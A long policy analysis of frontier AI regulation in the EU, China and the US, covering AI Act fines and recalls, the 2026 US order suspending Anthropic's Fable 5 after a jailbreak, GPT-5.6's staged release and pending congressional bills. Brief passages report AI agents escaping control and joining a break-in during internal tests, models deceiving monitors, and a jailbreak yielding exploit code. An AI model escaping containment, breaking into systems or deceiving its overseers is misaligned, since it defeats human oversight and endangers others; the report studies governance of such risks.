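The European Commission has unusually broad power to evaluate models. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging so that it can't watch the testers. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months. Evaluators with these powers have the legal backing and independence that Rosenbacke and colleagues found lacking in the inspectors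 Anthropic promised to admit.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that ignores the request faces a fine. A company that hosts its own model can comply by switching off access in the EU, but one that has published the weights can only stop offering them, because it cannot take back copies already downloaded.

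The implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. A developer might challenge this power in court because it appears in a procedural regulation that the Commission itself adopted, and the Act's article on measures does not mention it.

Before taking any of these steps, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. The EU often settles competition cases this way. These deals can change a company's conduct much faster than a fine if the commitments are specific enough to check.

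### How large a fine could be

Article 101 bases the maximum on turnover in the "preceding financial year", which in EU competition cases means the year before the decision. If the Commission fined Anthropic in 2027, the company's revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would put the maximum at

0.03 × $33.24 billion ≈ $997 million

If fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's $17 billion, the maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the most California can seek for one violation. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, above €9 billion. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million.

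Basing the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover favours companies that grow quickly. On nine-month figures, Anthropic's maximum fine rises about thirteenfold at the start of 2027.

A large maximum fine also does not guarantee deterrence. The invented breach used earlier to illustrate Becker's formula earned a developer $300 million and had a one-in-ten chance of detection. If the fine were $1.5 billion, the expected fine would be $150 million, half of the gain. The Commission would have to catch more than one in five such breaches to make them unprofitable.

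That makes the power to demand information important. The European Commission's *Article 101* applies the same 3% ceiling on fines to a company that fails to comply with a request for information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model, so a company can't lower its maximum fine by hiding evidence. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for such failures, but the official text has no lower tier.

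### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office calls informal technical talks its "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, but it moved quickly to formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent the first requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, during the weekend when Virkkunen announced them.

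One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks. By Mondaq's account, the figure of 30 refers to this second set, although Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) and other news reports presented the 30 companies as part of the response to the summer's hacking incidents. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

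The Commission's language then hardened. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which of them had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen saying that both companies had filed reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and she said the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

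In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Proceedings on that basis would test how far the Act's research exemption extends.

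A fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, could take years. The Commission opened its first case under the act, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company in December 2025. At that pace, a case against OpenAI that began now would end in late 2028, several generations of models later. The Commission could act faster through interim measures or binding commitments, but it has not yet used either with an AI developer.

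### What weakens the EU's hand

The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, did not change the rules for general-purpose models or their enforcement date. It mostly helped companies that use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the new dates for the rules on these "high-risk" uses as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery that other EU laws already regulate. The omnibus also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

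The main change for frontier developers is that they will deal more often with one regulator, the AI Office. It now supervises products, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the proposal as a further centralisation of enforcement. Centralisation avoids the uneven enforcement that EU privacy law has had under 27 national authorities, but it gives more work to an office that is already short of staff.

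Christoph describes the unit for systemic-risk models as small and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The Commission can call on a panel of 60 independent scientists and has hired an Oxford computer scientist as lead adviser. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is also building its own secure test environments. Until those are ready, it will depend heavily on companies' own reports.

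Developers can also keep a model out of Europe. Meta did so in 2024 with versions of its Llama models that could interpret images, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Most companies would lose a lot of business by giving up a market of 450 million people. But a threat to withhold a model is more credible when it is the company's most powerful one, which the company may prefer to keep for its own researchers or a few selected customers. A recall order has little effect on a model that was never on sale in the EU, even if that model can attack European computers from a server in Texas.

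Pressure from the US government is harder to measure. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and in December 2025 his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. The Commission has kept enforcing its laws. In January 2026 it opened a case over sexualised images made with xAI's Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), and in July it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large platforms. Recalling a leading American model would provoke the US government much more than either action.

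### China's approval before release

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm if its generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any public chatbot could. The company tests its model and submits the results to the CAC's provincial office, which may run its own tests before passing the application to Beijing. The process is officially a filing but works as a licence, because a company can't lawfully launch such a service without it. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services.

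A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, describes what the assessment covers. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of questions from a second bank, which covers forbidden topics. It may refuse no more than 5% of questions from a third bank, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions. The first category of risk in the standard is content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state. The numerical tests do little to measure whether a model could break into a computer network or escape its developer's control.

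Since September 2025, China has also required companies to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata, and online platforms must check for them. The EU introduced similar labelling duties in August 2026.

The interim measures share a gap with the AI Act. They exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. But the Chinese government has other ways to influence what happens inside a company. Chinese law requires companies to accommodate Communist Party organisations, and intelligence law requires them to assist the security services. The state also sometimes takes a small stake in a company, with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor acquired 1% of the main domestic subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the right to appoint one of its three directors.

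China still has no general AI law. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the interim measures leave out. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 had also included an AI law, but no bill followed.

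### Who restrains the regulator

China's system has what it needs to constrain companies effectively: clear tests, early information, officials who can refuse approval, and the threat of losing a huge market. But a company has little protection if an official is wrong or acts for political reasons. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the Cyberspace Administration of China ordered app stores to remove its app. It fined Didi about $1.2 billion a year later. The courts answer to the Communist Party, which also decides which political answers a chatbot may give. Each new duty on companies therefore also extends the government's control over what citizens can read.

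Before fining a developer, the European Commission must disclose its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and give the company access to the evidence. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The AI Act also binds public bodies in civilian matters. It bans some kinds of social scoring by governments as well as companies, and a separate supervisor enforces the rules against the EU's own institutions.

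These protections do not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which the Act exempts whoever operates them. A company that sells a model to both the public and an army still has its ordinary duties for that model, but the army's own system falls outside the Act. A member state's defence ministry could apparently keep using a model that the Commission had withdrawn from the civilian market as too dangerous.

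## Government control over the release of new models

The European Commission has the power to take a model off the market, but no American statute gives US officials the same power. The US government still took models off the market in June 2026 by telling Anthropic that foreigners needed an export licence to use its two newest ones. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a model at the government's request.

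### Testing agreements and the first refusal

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, and on 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can also measure abilities the safeguards would normally block.

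No test result obliged a company to delay a release. But *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts how the White House had already stopped Anthropic from expanding access to a model, without any formal process. Anthropic's Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. When Anthropic wanted to admit more companies, the White House refused, and Anthropic complied. The legal basis for the refusal is unclear. European officials had been pressing for access for their own key firms, so the decision also affected which countries could use the model to defend themselves.

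The White House was also preparing an executive order on reviewing models before release. Trump put off signing a draft in May because he feared it would hinder America's lead over China, CBS News reports. According to IAPP, the unsigned draft asked developers to submit models 90 days before release, and the version he signed cut this to 30 days.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, decides which models are "covered frontier models". The director consults other officials and relies on classified benchmarks of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. Other dangers are not considered, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be designated.

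A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the period ends when those partners get the model.

All of this is voluntary. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing them. This means only that the section creates no licensing power, though White House officials later described the clause as a bar on licensing. Another clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

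The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps in the order, which provides no new funding, lets officials define a covered model, and has no provision for a major developer that declines to take part. Storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could also make those systems a target for hackers.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

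On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

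According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the jailbreak to researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and makes its own models. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

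When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. If those results are right, the order kept a popular product from its users without removing the ability that worried officials.

Anthropic had good reason to play down the danger, and the government has not published a technical account to compare with Anthropic's version. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says that Amazon raised the alarm and Anthropic failed to take it seriously. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based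 on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed the letter had gone out without an interagency review. An ordinary export licence application would also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, which he reserved the right to change at any time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

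By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also made four promises to the government:

- earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff to help the testers
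- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and misuse
- dedicated teams and computing power for joint research
- work on a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry

Anthropic's promises went well beyond fixing one jailbreak. Some built on existing cooperation, so they don't prove that officials used the shutdown to extract concessions. But Anthropic was negotiating while its best product was offline, and Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited the company's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases as one sign of progress.

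### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says that extending them to the mere use of an AI model is unprecedented.

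The letter's legal basis looks weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, yet applied to foreigners of every nationality. The letter also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology. Neither provision establishes that a company exports a model when it lets someone use it.

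Export law treats some transfers inside the United States as exports. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a Brazilian colleague, the law can treat this as sending the code to Brazil. But a Fable user sends a question to a server and gets an answer back, without ever seeing the model's code or weights. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has explained that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology.

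The government would most likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival laboratory asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of copying Claude's abilities this way. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the finished version that runs on a computer, yet the rule on transfers inside the country expressly excludes the finished version. The distillation argument also fits the facts poorly, because a rival can distil any capable model, yet Commerce did not restrict Anthropic's other models.

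The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it. An order this short can easily end before a judge rules on it, and officials can then use the same legal theory again. The 2018 export control statute also exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute, but it can't ask a judge to decide whether the official weighed the evidence reasonably.

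### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. One was the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the other advises the president on science and technology. OpenAI had been briefing officials on the model for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launching it.

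On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI used milder wording in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer networks.

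CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the launch. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. A White House official disputed the source's account, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

The official was right that no law required OpenAI to get permission. But when OpenAI wanted to launch, officials asked it not to, and it launched only once they were satisfied. According to a second-hand report in Techopedia, Lutnick had phoned Sam Altman to warn against a public release without approval.

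The review did not prevent agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol inside OpenAI from joining the Hugging Face break-in. Officials were examining what customers might do with the model. They would have had to monitor OpenAI's own test network to notice what its agents were doing there.

### Why companies do as they are asked

When a congressman asked Kessler during his July testimony how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. The Fable order made that threat believable. The Miami Herald reported that the letter to Anthropic threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and the export statute allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Few executives would want to risk these penalties to challenge a legal theory in court, even a doubtful one.

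Delay is also cheap compared with a shutdown. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would raise a company's $50 billion annual revenue by 5%. Waiting 13 days would cost about $89 million in sales, and a six-month shutdown would cost $1.25 billion. If *q* is the chance that refusing leads to such a shutdown, the company does better to wait when

*q* × $1.25 billion > $89 million

which holds for any *q* above about 7%. The company may be almost certain that it would win in court and still decide to wait, because a victory would come after months of lost sales.

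The government can also hurt a developer in ways unrelated to a model's release. It buys AI systems and influences where companies can sell chips and build data centres. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk had already shown that officials would use procurement law in a dispute with a developer.

Developers also have their own reasons to cooperate. Government testers sometimes find flaws that a company's own staff miss, and a developer can tell nervous customers that officials examined its model before launch. Some companies would probably submit models even to an agency with no power over them, as they do in Britain.

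### A framework companies could read but not copy

The White House met its August deadline for designing the voluntary framework the order called for, but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The benchmarks and the threshold for coverage are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but an official told Axios only that this did not mean the government would broadcast it.

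Companies saw the final version at a White House meeting in early August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they could not scan or photograph it, so they had to work partly from memory. According to one source, the government in effect defined a covered model by telling companies that they would know one when they were building it.

Some of the remaining details leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) reports that the framework covered closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. During the review, models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on staff access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release. This makes the results more relevant to the final product, but the review does not cover the months when only the developer's own staff and agents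 are using a model.

The framework excluded open models, whose weights anyone can download. The administration soon began considering including them, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). The exclusion matters because an open model, Kimi K2.7, was among those that matched Fable 5 on the tasks behind the June order.

More than a month later, the framework was still not public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or disclose that it had taken place. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Without the standards or the findings, outsiders could not tell how demanding a test Astra had met.

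### The American testers and the British ones

CAISI has the staff to judge these models but little say over what happens to them. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the office apparently tested Fable 5 days before the shutdown, but that the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders. This is in tension with Kessler's testimony that the government's assessments came from CAISI. Both accounts could be true if CAISI supplied an evaluation and the decision-makers paid little attention to it.

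Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent head. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the administration's preferred term for AI. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. This might bring the centre money and attention, but it also makes it harder to deliver findings that the president's advisers don't want to hear.

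Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, cannot compel developers or block a release either. Its budget is about eight times that of CAISI, which the Associated Press puts at $10 million a year. Transformer includes a temporary loan, which brings the American agency's budget to $15 million and makes AISI's almost six times as large. Transformer also found that the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI does some of its testing in classified settings, so its findings may not appear in public documents, but the gap is unsurprising given the difference in money and staff.

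The UK's AISI depends on the goodwill of American companies, which depends partly on the American government. In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says that Politico first reported the request and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September.

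Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, explaining that only a set of US organisations could use it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but pointed out that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*).

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had then dropped the request. American developers can again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The episode lasted a few weeks, but it showed that Washington could suspend another country's safety testing as informally as it had delayed GPT-5.6.

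### Fast action and its costs

There are good reasons to let officials move quickly. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the letter arrived, and if the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, every extra day would have helped attackers. Congress could not have passed a law in that time. Defenders also benefit from a head start. A bank that gets a powerful model two weeks before criminals do can use it to find and fix its weak points. Critics accept much of this. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls security review before release reasonable in principle, and thezvi thinks a well-designed system of prior approval for the most capable models may already be necessary.

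Some secrecy is defensible, because a developer that knew the exact benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold. But this doesn't justify hiding the procedure. De Mooy points out that the government published the key lengths that triggered export controls on encryption while keeping its assessment methods classified. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation of AI, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

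Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Three large developers helped shape rules that smaller competitors could not read, and Fortune (2026) reports that the list of "trusted partners" was also secret. De Mooy estimates that around 100 organisations had early access to restricted models by August, with no published criteria for choosing them. A security company on the list can sell protection that its competitors cannot match, so its executives have a strong incentive to stay friendly with the officials who chose the partners.

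The government could itself benefit from early access to new models. The NSA, whose director decides which models the order covers, breaks into foreign computers as part of its work. Early access to a model that finds unknown software flaws would help it do so, and the agency loses the use of a flaw when a company repairs it. The order sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find vulnerabilities and distribute repairs. But the public can't check how often the government keeps a flaw for its own use instead of repairing it.

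The most serious objection is the lack of appeal, as the Fable case shows. Anthropic's main defence, which it made publicly on the day of the order, was that other models could do the same thing. It had first checked a report that it believed was behind the decision. But the government had described its evidence only verbally, so Anthropic could not be sure it was answering the right claim, and no independent official had to hear its answer. A duty to hand over the evidence and hold a prompt hearing would barely have slowed the government, and might have spared customers much of the 19 days.

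De Mooy proposes protections that would not slow government review much: a written explanation, an appeal to a different authority, and a fixed time limit, after which the company may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. An emergency order could work similarly, taking effect at once and expiring after perhaps two weeks unless the government defended it before a judge. Officials could still stop a dangerous release overnight, but a poorly justified order would last only days.

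Kessler told the House committee that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. Anthropic wants the government's power to block a release written into law, with a transparent process and technical evidence. A statute would serve Anthropic's interests, because it would also bind competitors and make the company less likely to offend officials by accident. It would also protect companies with fewer lawyers and less access to the White House, which have more to fear from a private letter than Anthropic does.

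## Proposals for a federal regulator that could stop a model

Members of Congress have begun drafting the kind of statute that Anthropic wants. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills from late 2026, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, preceded them in June. Congress had passed none of the four by early December.

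### Regulating the model, the use or the company

California and the EU identify the models they regulate mainly by training computation. Such thresholds become outdated quickly, because better training methods let a model below the threshold match an older one above it. A company can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more time to work on each answer, which does not add to its training computation.

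Rules on use govern what an organization such as a bank or hospital does with a model, rather than the model itself. Agencies that already know those industries can enforce these rules. But such rules would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began in OpenAI's own tests.

Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the company itself in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They say many of the dangers come from how a developer behaves as a whole, including how it guards its weights and what it lets unreleased models do. A rule tied to one model can miss these dangers. They suggest covering companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research, such as $1 billion a year, which would spare start-ups. Bank examiners similarly look at the whole bank as well as its individual loans.

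The main weakness of a spending threshold is that a small company can have a dangerous model. A start-up that spent $50 million copying a leading model's abilities would fall below a $1 billion threshold, however good its model was at hacking. A law could also cover companies based on their models' measured capabilities, but someone would then have to test the models of companies below the spending threshold.

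Under a framework proposed by Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, Congress would have to charter any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and the company would have to seek approval again every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework does not define "AI company". It would also make a developer's survival depend on a vote in Congress, which would give the company a strong reason to spend money on politics.

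### Licences, registers and private inspectors

A regulator can require developers to get approval before they release a model, or it can intervene after release. Requiring approval delays some harmless models. Intervening after release allows some harm to happen first, and is too late to stop a model whose weights have been published.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, argues that large AI models should need approval before release, much as aircraft need certification from the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test the models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei explains that Anthropic had earlier favoured only transparency because nobody yet knew what form the risks would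 take, and detailed rules might have missed the important ones. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to test for.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed two other approaches. One is a national register of large models, which she, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for in 2023. Developers would tell the government about each model in confidence, and could not lawfully offer an unregistered one. A register would cost little to run, and officials would at least know which models exist, but they would not know whether those models are safe. If officials could also remove a model from the register, they could block it as a licensing agency can, but would have no standard for deciding when to do so.

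Hadfield also developed a proposal for a "regulatory market" with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. The government would set the result it wants, such as an acceptably low risk of catastrophe, and license private bodies to work out how to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the idea, argues that these bodies, by competing, can improve their methods faster than legislators can amend a statute, and that the government can revoke the licence of any body whose work fails.

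The main weakness is that developers choose and pay their inspectors. Credit rating agencies had the same arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, and gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Revoking licences is a weak remedy, because a catastrophe may be the first clear evidence that a verifier was too lenient. The market would also have few customers. With five frontier developers, a strict verifier that lost one client might lose a fifth of its possible business.

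Government testers don't depend on developers for fees. Under a 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Energy Department would have tested the most powerful models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five laboratories to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a private industry built from scratch. It also warns that the strength of a testing requirement depends on the agency's capacity to keep up with releases.

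In July 2026 the White House was considering a compromise, a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). FINRA is a private organisation that a federal agency supervises. It can expel brokers, but it depends on them for its budget.

### From the Great American AI Act to the newer bills

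Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Its main duties would apply to developers above the same revenue and computing thresholds as the state laws. These developers would have to publish frameworks, report incidents to CAISI and submit to audits by CAISI-licensed verifiers, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

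The draft borrows heavily from the state laws but treats incidents differently. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an incident can be reportable even if it caused no actual harm. The Hugging Face break-in would therefore probably have counted as a loss of control. But the draft leaves out California's category for models that deceive their developers, so a company might not have to report a model that deceived its monitors but did nothing else.

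The draft's sponsors split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. None of the pieces had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The July version of FRONTIER would require large developers to publish a framework and hire an auditor every year to check that they followed it. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was adequate, according to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The Illinois audits do not cover whether a framework is adequate. Trahan has since revised the bill to add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement,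 but Obernolte has not yet formally supported it.

Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate a day later. SAFE would require models to meet government safety standards. FRONTIER has no binding federal standards, so its verifiers would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

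### One model under three bills

A hypothetical developer has $12 billion in annual revenue and has spent $20 billion on AI development in three years. It finishes training a model in June 2027, starts using it to write the company's own software in July, and plans to sell the model in October.

| | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests it | Government evaluators inside the company | An independent verification organisation | A licensed verification organisation |
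| Who can block it | The Commerce Secretary | The new Commerce regulator, by refusing approval | The government, through emergency restrictions |
| What happens before internal use in July | Evaluators test the model | The approval requirement concerns release | The verifier's review of the company covers internal use |
| What happens before sale in October | The model must meet government standards | The company must get approval | The verifier assesses the company's safeguards, but no licence is needed |

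The FRONTIER column uses the developer tiers and emergency powers of the July version.

SAFE would catch the model earliest, because a government evaluator could be there if it tried to break out of its test environment in June. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licence as applying only to release. If so, the company's agents could work with the model for three months before anyone had to approve it. FRONTIER would have an outsider look at internal use, but the government could impose emergency restrictions only when catastrophe was imminent. Even Fathom, which supports the bill, wants officials to be able to demand repairs earlier.

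The effective dates reverse this ranking. Most of SAFE's provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, they would begin on 1 September 2028, eleven months after the imaginary model went on sale. Only the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would apply almost immediately, and the secretary would have to use it without the embedded evaluators' evidence.

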